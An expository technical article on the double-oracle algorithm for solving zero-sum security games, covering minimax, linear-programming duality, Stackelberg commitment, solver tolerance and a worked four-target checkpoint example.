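# The double-oracle algorithm for zero-sum security games, and what errors in the payoff matrix do to it

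## Security games as zero-sum games

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards, patrols or checkpoints to protect everything, and an attacker, who chooses where to strike. The model comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on other people's decisions. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two programs based on security games: ARMOR, which Los Angeles International Airport used to place road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs, and IRIS, which helped the US Federal Air Marshals Service assign marshals to flights.

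Solving a security game means finding the schedule that leaves the attacker the least to gain. This is routine for a small game, but in a large one each side may have billions of possible plans. The double-oracle algorithm can solve such a game without listing them all. It starts with a few plans and adds another only when one side could do better by using it. The payoffs are often estimates from simulation or an approximate model, and their errors carry over into the resulting schedule.

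### Plans, payoffs and mixed strategies

A pure strategy is one complete plan for one player, such as one placement of all the checkpoints or one route to a target. The payoff matrix A has a row for every pure strategy of the defender and a column for every pure strategy of the attacker. Its entry A(i,j) is what the attacker gains when defender plan i meets attacker plan j. The game is zero-sum if the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, so that one table describes both sides. The defender then wants a row with small entries and the attacker a column with large ones. (Many texts give the rows to the maximiser instead, which changes only the labels.)

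Either player may also choose a pure strategy at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, written p for the defender and q for the attacker. Its support is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. The opponent may know the distribution but not which pure strategy was drawn (von Stengel, 2022, *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*). The attacker's expected payoff is the sum of p(i) A(i,j) q(j) over all i and j.

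A best response to an opponent's mixed strategy is a pure strategy that does at least as well against it as any other pure strategy. No mixture does better, because a mixture's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies, and an average can't exceed its largest term. Checking each of the attacker's pure strategies is therefore enough to find the worst case for p.

### A game with four targets

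Suppose four targets are worth 10, 6, 3 and 2 to the attacker. The defender can cover one of them, the attacker strikes one, and a strike on a covered target yields 0. The payoff matrix is:

| | strike 1 | strike 2 | strike 3 | strike 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cover 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| cover 2 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| cover 3 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| cover 4 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

A guard who always stands at target 1 concedes 6, since an attacker who knows this goes to target 2. A guard who always stands at any other target concedes 10. Defenders randomise because attackers gather information and can work out where a predictable guard will not be.

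But randomising helps only if the probabilities are right. A guard who picks among the four targets with equal probability leaves target 1 open three-quarters of the time, so the attacker can expect 7.5 there. This is worse for the defender than always guarding target 1. Guarding each target with probability proportional to its value lowers the expected loss to about 5.24.

The best odds follow from a rule that Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) use in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*. To hold the attacker to an expected gain of x at a target worth v, the defender must cover it with probability at least 1 − x/v. Start with the most valuable target and raise its coverage until it is no more tempting than the second, which takes 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. From there raise the coverage of both together. Pushing both down to 3, the point at which target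 3 begins to matter, would take 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 guards, and the defender has one. So x settles where the two coverages add up to one:

(1 − x/10) + (1 − x/6) = 1, which gives x = 3.75.

The defender covers target 1 with probability 0.625 and target 2 with probability 0.375. Targets 3 and 4 get no coverage because they yield only 3 and 2 even when undefended. No other distribution does as well, because holding the attacker to 3.75 takes a probability of at least 0.625 on target 1 and at least 0.375 on target 2, and these already sum to 1.

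If the attacker strikes only targets 1 and 2, with probabilities q(1) and q(2), its expected gain is 6q(2) when the defender covers target 1 and 10q(1) when the defender covers target 2. The attacker maximizes the smaller of these by making them equal, which gives q(1) = 0.375 and q(2) = 0.625. The expected gain is then 3.75 in both cases, and it would be 7.5 if the defender covered target 3 or 4.

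The attacker strikes the less valuable target more often so that the defender can't do better by always guarding one target. If the attacker struck target 1 more than 37.5% of the time, the defender could always guard it and lose less than 3.75 on average.

### The value of the game and Nash equilibrium

Both calculations ended at 3.75 because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. For any p, let the upper bound U(p) be the attacker's largest expected payoff over all columns. For any q, let the lower bound L(q) be the attacker's smallest expected payoff over all rows. L(q) never exceeds U(p). By the theorem, the smallest possible U(p) equals the largest possible L(q) in every finite two-player zero-sum game, and this common amount is the value of the game. Without randomisation the two can differ. In the table above, the best fixed row limits the attacker to 6, while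 the best fixed column guarantees the attacker 0.

A strategy p that minimizes U(p) is a minimax strategy, and a strategy q that maximizes L(q) is a maximin strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (p, q) in which neither player can gain by switching strategies alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of a minimax and a maximin strategy, as Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*.

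A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all have the same value. They are also interchangeable, so the defender's strategy from one equilibrium and the attacker's strategy from any other also form an equilibrium. The defender therefore needs to find only one equilibrium and doesn't have to guess which one the attacker is playing.

### Regret and gap

Numerical methods usually stop a little short of equilibrium, and the gap U(p) − L(q) measures how far away they are. The gap is the sum of the two players' regrets, where a player's regret is the amount that player could gain by switching to a best response while the other keeps the same strategy. The attacker's regret is U(p) minus the current expected payoff, and the defender's is the current expected payoff minus L(q), so the current payoff cancels in the sum. The gap is never negative and is zero exactly at an equilibrium.

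If the defender covers each of the four targets with probability 1/4 and the attacker strikes targets 1 and 2 with probability 1/2 each, the expected payoff is 6. The attacker could get 7.5 by always striking target 1, so U(p) = 7.5 and the attacker's regret is 1.5. The defender could hold the attacker to 3 by always covering target 1, so L(q) = 3 and the defender's regret is 3. The gap between the bounds is 4.5, and the value of the game, 3.75, necessarily lies between them.

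An ε-equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player's regret exceeds ε, so the pair just described is a 3-equilibrium. *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) states that an ε-equilibrium has a gap of at most 2ε, and that a pair whose gap is below ε is an ε-equilibrium.

The two regrets can mislead a defender who wants to judge p on its own. In the example, the defender's regret is twice the attacker's, but it measures p only against one particular q. Against a well-informed attacker, a defender who plays p loses 7.5 in expectation, which is 3.75 above the value. The attacker's q guarantees 3, only 0.75 below the value. These two shortfalls also add up to the gap of 4.5, but they divide it differently. In a large game nobody knows the value in advance, so the defender can rely on U(p), which limits the loss whatever the attacker does.

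### An attacker who watches first

So far, neither player has seen the other's strategy before choosing their own. Real attackers often carry out surveillance, so a common model of security is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender (the leader) commits to a strategy and the attacker (the follower) responds to it.

In a zero-sum game, a defender who randomises neither loses nor gains by committing first. An attacker who knows p will choose the column with the highest expected payoff, U(p), so the defender's best commitment is the p that minimises U(p), which is by definition a minimax strategy. No mixture can hold this attacker's expected payoff below the minimax value. In the four-target game, an attacker who has watched the guard for a year knows the probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375, but still expects 3.75 from either target.

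The defender must keep each day's draw secret. An attacker who can see where the guard is standing today takes 6 when the guard is at target 1 and 10 when the guard is at target 2, an average of 7.5 over the defender's mixture. Randomising does not help against such an attacker, so the defender should stay at target 1 and concede 6. Conitzer makes the general point that committing to a mixture is different from randomising over which pure strategy to commit to.

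Some leaders must commit to a fixed plan. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (Caragiannis, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) studies taxi fleets that cannot in practice be dispatched at random. The leader's best mixed strategy in this game can be computed in polynomial time, but deciding whether a fixed assignment can win the leader any riders is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

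Outside zero-sum games, commitment can be worth a great deal. Conitzer's example has a row player choosing Up or Down and a column player choosing Left or Right, with these payoffs (row player first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up always gives the row player one more than Down, so in simultaneous play the row player chooses Up, the column player chooses Left, and the row player gets 1. If the row player can commit to Down first, the column player chooses Right and the row player gets 2. Committing to Up and Down with equal odds makes the column player indifferent, and if the tie goes to Right, the row player gets 2.5. Commitment helps the leader here because it can lead the follower to make a choice that is better for the leader. It has no such advantage in a zero-sum game, where any gain for the follower is an equal loss for the leader.

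Korzhyk and colleagues show the same thing in a security game. One guard covers either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 10 if the target is covered and 9 if not, while an attack on target 2 gives −2 if covered and −3 if not. The attacker gets 2 at target 1 if it is covered and 5 if not, 3 at target 2 if it is covered and 4 if not, and at most 1 elsewhere. If the defender commits to covering each pair half the time, targets 1 and 2 are equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender gets 9.5 if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour by choosing target 1. Without commitment, the defender always covers targets 1 and 2, because targets 3 and 4 are never worth attacking. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2.

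The games behind the deployed systems are not zero-sum. An attacker may care about the cost of the operation or its propaganda value, neither of which is a loss to the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if the attacker strikes a single target, and covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, the defender's equilibrium strategies in simultaneous play are the same as in the zero-sum game built from the attacker's payoffs alone. If a guard assigned to a group of targets may also cover any part of the group, the defender's best strategies to commit to are also among these equilibrium strategies. The result no longer holds when the attacker can hit several targets at once.

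### Why nobody can write out the matrix

Solving the four-target game took a few lines because the table has sixteen entries. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011), in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, took up a problem that the Mumbai police faced after the attacks of 2008, when they began to place a limited number of inspection checkpoints on the city's roads. The attacker starts at one of several source nodes of a road network and follows a path to a target. The defender places k checkpoints on edges. A path that avoids every checkpoint earns the attacker the value of the target, and any other path earns 0. (The four-target game is the special case of one source, one private road to each target and one checkpoint.)

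In a fully connected graph with 20 nodes there are 190 edges, and five checkpoints can be placed on them in about 2 billion ways. The attacker has about 6.6 × 10^18 paths that never visit a node twice if any node can be the source and any other the target, or about 1.7 × 10^16 if both are fixed. Even with both fixed, the matrix has about 3 × 10^25 entries, and a computer filling in a billion entries per second would need about a billion years. The simplified map of southern Mumbai that Jain and colleagues used has about 250 intersections and 600 streets, on which ten checkpoints can be placed in roughly 1.5 × 10^21 ways.

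We can solve some large games without listing every plan. Assigning 10 guards to 100 targets gives 1.7 × 10^13 plans, but if the payoff depends only on whether the attacked target has a guard, the defender can work with 100 coverage probabilities, one per target. Kiekintveld and colleagues solve such games this way, and the derivation of 0.625 and 0.375 above used the same method.

The shortcut can cause large errors on a road network. An earlier method, RANGER, estimated the chance of catching an attacker by adding up the coverage probabilities of the edges along the path. This double-counts cases where two checkpoints are on the same path. Jain and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints, three parallel roads from the source to a target worth 1, and a single road from there to a second target worth H. The attacker can get more than H/6 against any plan consistent with RANGER's probabilities,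 but a defender who always blocks the onward road and one of the three parallel roads at random holds the attacker to 2/3. The gap between these payoffs grows without limit as H does.

Solving the full matrix directly also fails on games much smaller than these. In *Layered Graph Security Games*, Černý, Ling and colleagues (2024) modelled patrols and pursuits on maps of real places, including Lower Manhattan and a New York state park, in games with up to about 10^12 paths. A solver given the full game could not finish even modest instances within six hours. But the equilibria they found for the larger games put positive probability on only a tiny fraction of the paths, much as the equilibrium of the four-target game never uses targets 3 and 4.

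## Solving a small game with a linear program

An equilibrium may use only a few plans, so a much smaller game can have the same equilibrium as the full one if it contains those plans. The plans found so far for a player form that player's pool, and in the restricted game each player may use only plans from their own pool. The double-oracle algorithm solves a restricted game in every round, usually with a linear program, which minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities.

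### The defender's program

The defender wants the mixture p with the lowest worst case. A worst case is a maximum over the attacker's plans, which is not a linear function of p, but an extra variable u gets round this. Let u be a ceiling on the attacker's expected payoff, and push the ceiling down as far as it will go:

minimise u subject to

- Σ_i p(i) A(i,j) ≤ u for every attacker plan j in the pool,
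- Σ_i p(i) = 1,
- p(i) ≥ 0 for every defender plan i in the pool.

At the optimum, u equals the largest of the sums on the left, because otherwise the defender could lower u. In the checkpoint game of Jain and colleagues, each path in the attacker's pool contributes one constraint, whose left side is the target's value times the probability that no checkpoint lies on the path.

Take the four-target game from the previous section and suppose that each pool contains only the plans for targets 1 and 4:

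| | strike 1 | strike 4 |
|---|---|---|
| cover 1 | 0 | 2 |
| cover 4 | 10 | 0 |

The linear program minimises u subject to 10p(4) ≤ u, 2p(1) ≤ u and p(1) + p(4) = 1. Covering target 1 more often relaxes the first constraint and tightens the second, so the best p makes the two left sides equal. Then 10(1 − p(1)) = 2p(1), which gives p(1) = 5/6 and u = 5/3.

Von Stengel also gives a more compact form, which works whenever the value is positive. It divides every probability by u, writing y(i) = p(i)/u. The y(i) then sum to 1/u, so minimising u means maximising their sum, subject to Σ_i y(i) A(i,j) ≤ 1 for every j. Here the constraints give 2y(1) ≤ 1 and 10y(4) ≤ 1, so the largest sum is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and u = 1/0.6 = 5/3, as before. If the value might not be positive, one can add a large enough constant to every payoff, which raises the value by that constant and leaves the optimal mixtures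 unchanged.

### The attacker's program

No mixture lets the defender do better than 5/3. Multiplying the first constraint by 1/6 and the second by 5/6, then adding them, gives (5/3)p(4) + (5/3)p(1) ≤ u. The left side is 5/3 for every p, so u is at least 5/3.

The same trick works in any restricted game. Choose weights q(j) ≥ 0 that sum to 1, multiply constraint j by q(j), and add up all the constraints:

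u ≥ Σ_j q(j) Σ_i p(i) A(i,j) = Σ_i p(i) [Σ_j A(i,j) q(j)].

The right side is an average of the bracketed sums, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. If w is a number that none of the bracketed sums falls below, then u ≥ w for every p. The best lower bound of this kind comes from a second linear program, called the dual of the first:

maximise w subject to

- Σ_j A(i,j) q(j) ≥ w for every defender plan i in the pool,
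- Σ_j q(j) = 1,
- q(j) ≥ 0 for every attacker plan j in the pool.

The weights used as multipliers are non-negative and sum to 1, so they are also a mixed strategy for the attacker. The bracketed sum is the attacker's expected payoff from this strategy against defender plan i, and w is the lowest such payoff over all defender plans. The dual is therefore the attacker's problem of finding a maximin strategy. In the example, its constraints are 2q(4) ≥ w and 10q(1) ≥ w, and the solution is q(1) = 1/6, q(4) = 5/6 and w = 5/3.

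So far this shows only that w never exceeds u. The two optimal values are in fact equal. At an optimal p, some constraints are binding, meaning that their left sides equal u. No shift of probability between defender plans lowers all the binding left sides at once, since that would allow a smaller u. By Farkas's lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities, there must then be a mixture q of the attacker plans whose constraints are binding, against which no shift of probability helps the defender. Every defender plan with positive probability in p therefore gives the attacker the same expected payoff c against q, and every other plan in the pool gives at least c. The expected payoff of p against q is then c, and it is also u because q uses only plans that earn exactly u against p. Since c = u, q guarantees the attacker u, and w = u.

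This equality is the minimax theorem for the restricted game. Von Stengel recounts that when George Dantzig described linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann replied with a lecture on duality, which he conjectured was equivalent to his 1928 minimax theorem. The minimax theorem follows easily from duality. Dantzig's proof of the converse, published in 1951, relied on an extra assumption that von Stengel's proof does not need.

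In practice one solve is enough. A linear-programming solver returns the multipliers of the constraints along with the solution, and Jain and colleagues read the attacker's mixture off them. (Some solvers report these multipliers with a minus sign.)

### Missing plans are missing variables and missing constraints

In the defender's program, each defender plan is a variable and each attacker plan is a constraint. Leaving out a defender plan fixes its probability at zero, which limits the defender's options and so can only raise u. Leaving out an attacker plan removes a constraint, which can only lower u. When both pools are incomplete, the restricted value can therefore be above or below the true one. In the example, the restricted value is 5/3 and the value of the full game is 3.75.

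The missing constraint for strike 2 would be 6 ≤ u, because strike 2 earns 6 whether the defender covers target 1 or target 4. The current u falls short of this by 13/3. The missing constraint for strike 3 would be 3 ≤ u, and u falls short by 4/3. The largest shortfall always belongs to the plan that earns most against p, which is the attacker's best response.

A defender plan missing from the linear program is worth adding if its reduced cost, Σ_j A(i,j) q(j) − w, is negative. This means that its expected loss against the attacker's current mixture q is less than w. The plan with the lowest reduced cost is the defender's best response. Covering target 2 gives an expected loss of 10 × 1/6 + 2 × 5/6 = 10/3, so its reduced cost is +5/3, and the same holds for target 3. Neither plan would help yet, even though the equilibrium of the full game covers target 2 with probability 0.375. Covering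 target 2 becomes useful once the attacker's pool contains strike 2.

An oracle is a procedure that returns a best response from among all of a player's plans, including those nobody has listed. It can therefore find the missing constraint or variable that matters most without writing out the others. Optimisers call adding constraints this way row generation, and adding variables column generation. The rows and columns are those of the linear program, so a new defender plan is a row of A but a column of the defender's program and a row of the attacker's. *Aggregated Column Generation for Two-Stage Stochastic Mixed-Integer Programs* (Kothari, Luedtke and Marshall, 2026) states the general rule that a column with negative reduced cost corresponds to a violated constraint of the dual. The double-oracle algorithm generates both rows and columns.

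### Benders' decomposition and the single-oracle method

If one player has only a few plans, it is enough to generate plans for the other. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) begins with this case. A robot must cross a building that it has a map of, while an opponent places sensors to watch it. The robot minimises its expected cost, so it takes the defender's place in the notation used here. The linear program includes every sensor placement from the start, and the method adds routes one at a time.

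For a given mixture q of sensor placements, let L(q) be the expected cost of the robot's best route. Each route's cost is linear in q, so L is the lower edge of a collection of straight lines (or planes, with more than two placements). The opponent wants the q where L is highest. The algorithm finds the highest point using only the routes it has so far, then runs a shortest-path search against the resulting q. If the search returns a new route, that route's line passes below the point, so the point is not on L. If it returns a route already in the pool, the point is the maximum of L, and the multipliers of the constraints give the robot's mixture over routes.

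This applies a method that Benders published in 1962 for splitting a linear program into two parts. A master program chooses some of the variables, a subproblem finds the best values of the rest, and the subproblem's answer is added to the master as a new constraint. McMahan (2006), in *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability*, points out that Benders' method is the dual of Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, which adds variables to the master program instead.

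An advantage of the single-oracle method is that the restricted value errs in a known direction, since only one player's pool is incomplete. Hu, Jin and Yang (2026), in *The Price of Covertness*, use it for a vehicle that must cross a current without being detected. The defender has four possible sensor sites, and the vehicle has infinitely many routes. After seven calls to the route oracle, the upper and lower bounds differed by at most 0.4% of the game's value, and the vehicle's mixed strategy used four of the seven routes. They also prove that the vehicle never needs more routes than there are sites. The bounds apply to the game on the oracle's grid, so they don't include the error from replacing the continuous problem with that grid.

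*Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2017) studies games in which someone hides a bomb in one of n boxes and a searcher chooses the order in which to open them. The searcher has n! possible orders, but given a fast oracle for the searcher, the ellipsoid method solves such a game in time polynomial in n. The method is extremely slow in practice, and the paper includes it only for its theoretical interest.

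The single-oracle method becomes impractical when both players have many plans. Two sensors and 100 possible locations give 4,950 placements, and in the robot problem each placement needs a list of costs covering the whole map. On the largest map McMahan and colleagues used, 32 such lists took up about 236 megabytes. This led them to use an oracle for each player.

### Which optimum the solver returns

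A restricted game can have many optimal mixtures. Suppose the defender's pool contains cover 1 and cover 4, and the attacker's pool only strike 3. Strike 3 earns 3 against both defender plans, so every p is optimal and u = 3. In the full game, however, always covering target 1 concedes 6, while always covering target 4 concedes 10. The solver's arbitrary choice among these mixtures therefore determines which plan the attacker's oracle returns next and how tight the upper bound is.

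The simplex method returns a vertex (a corner) of the set of optimal solutions. In this game, that vertex is one of the two pure strategies. An interior-point (or barrier) method converges to a point near the middle of the set, so it would give each plan a probability of about one half unless a final "crossover" step moves the answer to a vertex.

In column generation, vertex solutions are known to jump from one extreme to another between rounds, which slows convergence. Most remedies look for a more central solution. *Smooth and flexible dual optimal inequalities* (2020) describes one method that solves each master program several times and averages the optimal multipliers, and another that stops an interior-point solver early at a well-centred point. In *Solving the Minimum Convex Partition of Point Sets with Integer Programming* (2020), replacing the simplex method with a barrier method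 made column generation significantly faster, while a standard smoothing technique made no noticeable difference. The advantage may depend on problem size. According to *Detour Dual Optimal Inequalities for Column Generation* (2021), Gondzio and colleagues found that ordinary column generation was efficient on small problems and that the interior-point version did best on larger ones. None of these problems were security games, where central solutions may not work better, so it is worth trying both kinds of solver.

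A vertex solution has the advantage of mixing no more defender plans than there are attacker plans in the pool, whereas an interior solution may give some probability to every optimal plan. Mixtures of fewer plans are easier to carry out and can reduce the oracles' computation. McMahan and colleagues attribute the speed of their double-oracle method to its tendency to use mixtures with small support.

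Solving the linear program often takes only a small share of the running time. In the robot experiments, the route oracle took at least 90% of it. But Kothari and colleagues describe planning problems with so many constraints linking their parts that the master program becomes slow.

### Solver tolerance and ε_solve

A linear program has an exact solution, and Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that a strongly polynomial algorithm for finding it has existed since November 2026. Huiberts also notes that practical simplex codes perturb the bounds or costs of the problem. Everyday solvers work in floating-point arithmetic and accept a constraint that fails by less than a tolerance, commonly around 10⁻⁶, so the reported u can be slightly below the attacker's true best payoff in the pool, and some probabilities may be slightly negative.

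The fix is to set negative probabilities to zero, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and recompute both players' worst cases from the payoff matrix. Payoffs should also be scaled to a range such as 0 to 1 before solving, because the solver's tolerance is an absolute number. If every payoff were below 10⁻⁶, the solver would accept almost any mixture as optimal.

The recomputed worst cases give the gap that the solver leaves inside the restricted game:

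ε_solve = max_j Σ_i p(i) A(i,j) − min_i Σ_j A(i,j) q(j),

where i and j range over the pools. It is zero for an exact solution and tiny for a good linear-programming solver. With estimated payoffs it will usually be much smaller than the errors in the payoffs themselves. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), which applies double oracle to such estimates, still solves each restricted game with a standard linear program.

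Iterative solvers leave a larger gap. In fictitious play, which McMahan describes in his thesis, both players repeatedly choose a best response to the average of the opponent's past choices, and the averages converge to an equilibrium. If the game on targets 1 and 4 starts with cover 1 against strike 1, the attacker then switches to strike 4, while the defender keeps covering target 1. After six rounds the attacker's average is 1/6 on strike 1 and 5/6 on strike 4, which is optimal and guarantees 5/3. The defender's average still puts all its weight on cover 1, which concedes 2. The gap ε_solve is therefore 2 − 5/3 = 1/3, a fifth of the value. Stopping early is safe as long as the user computes this gap.

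Such methods make sense when the pools are so large that a linear program becomes slow or runs out of memory, because they only need to multiply the payoff matrix by a mixture repeatedly. A smaller error requires more multiplications. For the best method in *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025), the bound on their number grows roughly as ε^(−5/6) to ε^(−8/9) as the error ε shrinks, depending on the structure of the matrix, so making the error ten times smaller raises the bound by a factor of about seven or eight.

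Even if neither oracle can find a plan that beats the best one in its player's pool, the pair (p, q) still has a gap of ε_solve in the full game. This gap can be removed only by solving the restricted game more accurately, not by adding more plans.

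## The double-oracle loop and its stopping test

Solving a restricted game gives each player a mixture that is optimal within the pools. The two oracles then show whether either player could do better with a plan from outside them. McMahan and colleagues joined these operations into a loop, the double-oracle algorithm:

1. Put at least one plan in each player's pool. Any plan will do.
2. Solve the restricted game. The solution consists of the defender's mixture p, the attacker's mixture q and the restricted value u.
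3. Give q to the defender's oracle, which searches all of the defender's plans for the plan i′ with the smallest expected loss against q. That loss is the lower bound L(q).
4. Give p to the attacker's oracle, which searches all of the attacker's plans for the plan j′ with the largest expected gain against p. That gain is the upper bound U(p).
5. Keep the lowest U(p) from any round so far, together with its p, and the highest L(q), together with its q.
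6. If the difference between these two bounds is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop and return the p and q from step 5.
7. Otherwise add i′ and j′ to the pools, compute their payoffs against the plans in the opposing pool, and go back to step 2.

Step 5 comes from the version in McMahan's thesis. The 2003 paper compares only the bounds of the current round.

The algorithm uses only a very small part of the payoff matrix. If each pool starts with one plan and gains at most one per round, the restricted game in round t has at most t² entries. The longest run in the 2003 experiments took 47 rounds, which by this bound is at most 2,209 payoffs. In the checkpoint game of Jain and colleagues, computing a payoff means checking whether a set of checkpoints touches a path.

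### Why the loop ends at an equilibrium

The value v of the game is the smallest U(p) over all defender mixtures and the largest L(q) over all attacker mixtures, so the p and q from the restricted game satisfy L(q) ≤ v ≤ U(p) in every round.

This argument holds however p and q were found, so the best p and the best q may come from different rounds. If the gap between their bounds is at most ε, they form an ε-equilibrium, and p concedes at most ε more than the value of the game.

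The restricted value u lies between the two bounds computed in the same round. Some plan in the attacker's pool earns u against p, and the attacker's oracle searches all plans, including those in the pool, so U(p) ≥ u. The same argument for the defender gives L(q) ≤ u.

Now suppose both replies are already in their pools. Since p is optimal in the restricted game, no plan in the attacker's pool earns more than u against p, so U(p) = u. Likewise, L(q) = u. The gap is then zero, and (p, q) is an equilibrium of the full game, even if the restricted game contains only a tiny part of it.

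So whenever the gap is positive, at least one reply is new and at least one pool grows. A finite game has only finitely many plans to add, so the loop must end. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAP-DO*, state that the number of enlargements can't exceed the total number of plans missing from the two players' initial pools. In the worst case the pools end up holding every plan, and the last restricted game is the full game. For a game with billions of plans, this limit is too large to be a useful guide to running time, and Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, construct games on which the loop is that slow.

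The proof assumes exact oracles and an exact solution to the linear program. Solving the restricted game inexactly leaves the gap ε_solve from the previous section, which adding new plans will not remove.

The proof also assumes a finite game. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) extends it to players who choose from a continuous range, such as any division of an army among several battlefields. The loop may then run forever if ε is zero, but it ends after finitely many rounds for any positive ε. The theorem requires a payoff that varies continuously with both plans, so it doesn't cover a game in which the payoff jumps from 0 to the full value of a target when the attacker moves slightly out of a sensor's range.

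### A run on the four-target game

The targets are worth 10, 6, 3 and 2, and the defender can cover one of them. Suppose both pools start with only the plan for target 4, the least useful starting point.

| Round | Defender's pool | Attacker's pool | p | q | u | L(q) | U(p) | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | cover 4 | strike 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | strike 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4, 1 | cover 4 | strike 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | cover 1 |
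| 3 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | cover 1: 5/6, cover 4: 1/6 | strike 1: 1/6, strike 4: 5/6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6 | strike 2 |
| 4 | 4, 1 | 4, 1, 2 | cover 1: 0.4 or more, cover 4: the rest | strike 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | cover 2 |
| 5 | 4, 1, 2 | 4, 1, 2 | cover 1: 0.625, cover 2: 0.375 | strike 1: 0.375, strike 2: 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | none |

In round 1 the only possible outcome is a strike on a covered target, worth 0. The attacker's best response to a guard who always stands at target 4 is to strike target 1, for a payoff of 10. The defender's best response to strike 4 is cover 4, which is already in the pool. In round 2 the attacker strikes target 1 every time and the defender has no plan in the pool that covers it, so the defender's oracle returns cover 1.

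Round 3 solves the two-by-two game from the previous section, which has value 5/3. The attacker's best response to the defender's mixture p is to strike target 2, which neither of the defender's plans covers, for a payoff of 6. In round 4 the attacker strikes target 2 with probability 1, and the defender's oracle returns the plan of covering target 2.

Round 5 gives the mixtures derived earlier from the coverage rule. Against this p, the attacker earns 3 by striking target 3 and 2 by striking target 4, both less than 3.75. Against this q, the defender concedes 7.5 by covering either target 3 or target 4, which is more than 3.75. Neither oracle finds an improvement, so the loop stops. Target 3 never entered either pool, and the plans for target 4, which were in the pools from the start, have zero probability.

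The lower bound fell from 1.67 in round 3 to 0 in round 4. In round 3 the attacker split its strikes between targets 1 and 4, so it still gained something against any single guard post. Once strike 2 was in the pool, the attacker gave up this split because no defender plan in the restricted game could stop strike 2, although one plan in the full game stops it completely. Adam and colleagues also note that the gap can widen from one round to the next, even in finite games. A user who has to stop after round 4 has a gap of 6 using only the latest bounds, but 4.33 using the lower bound from round 3. The attacker mixture that guarantees that lower bound is the one from round 3.

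Round 4 also has many optimal defender mixtures. Strike 2 earns 6 however the defender mixes cover 1 and cover 4, and strike 1 earns at most 6 as long as the defender covers target 1 with probability at least 0.4, so every such mixture is optimal. The solver's choice among them doesn't affect the rest of this run, because U(p) is 6 for all of them and the attacker's only optimal mixture is strike 2.

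### Where to start

The proof works for any initial pools, but the number of rounds depends on them. If both pools start with the plan for target 1, the bounds are (0, 6), (0, 6) and (3.75, 3.75), and the loop ends after three rounds instead of five. If they start with the plans for targets 1 and 2, the first round confirms the equilibrium.

In *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, Jain, Conitzer and Tambe build the initial pools for road networks around the most valuable target. They find the smallest set of roads whose closure would cut this target off from every source, and sample checkpoint placements from those roads. For each placement, they add the attacker's shortest path that avoids the checkpoints. They reason that the attacker goes for the most valuable target whenever a path to it is open, so the early rounds would produce such plans anyway.

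Jain, Conitzer and Tambe found that adding plans to the initial pools in simple ways could lengthen the run, and that using all the targets worked less well than using only the most valuable one. A likely reason is that extra plans make every restricted game larger and can spread the mixtures over more plans, which increases the oracles' computation.

Old solutions are another source of initial plans when a defender must solve many similar games. CAP-DO trains a model on earlier runs to predict which plans will be useful under new target values and costs. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested it on games in which the defender inspects three targets out of 30 and the attacker attacks three, so each player has 4,060 plans. They gave each pool 50 predicted plans and allowed three enlargements. The gap fell to 5% of the payoff scale or less in 88.0% of 150 test runs. It fell that far in 74.0% of runs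 when a hand-written rule chose the 50 plans, and in 0.7% with an ordinary start.

The comparison with the ordinary start is uneven, because the ordinary start began with fewer plans and three enlargements add at most three per player. The comparison with the hand-written rule is more informative. For games with 40 targets, solving the 100 training games took about 286 seconds, and a defender with only one game to solve might never save that much time.

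A bad prediction adds rounds but can't make the final answer wrong, because the oracles still search every plan in the new game.

### How to enlarge the pools

The 2003 algorithm computes both players' replies against the same restricted solution and adds both. In the run above, one of the two was always in its pool already, so each round added one plan. An alternative is to add one player's reply, solve the restricted game again, and then call the other player's oracle. McMahan suggests that this may help when the restricted game takes negligible time to solve, since each oracle then works with more recent information. He didn't test it for double oracle, but in fictitious play on a simplified poker game, updating the players in turn took about 10 minutes to reach bounds that took about 20 minutes with simultaneous updates.

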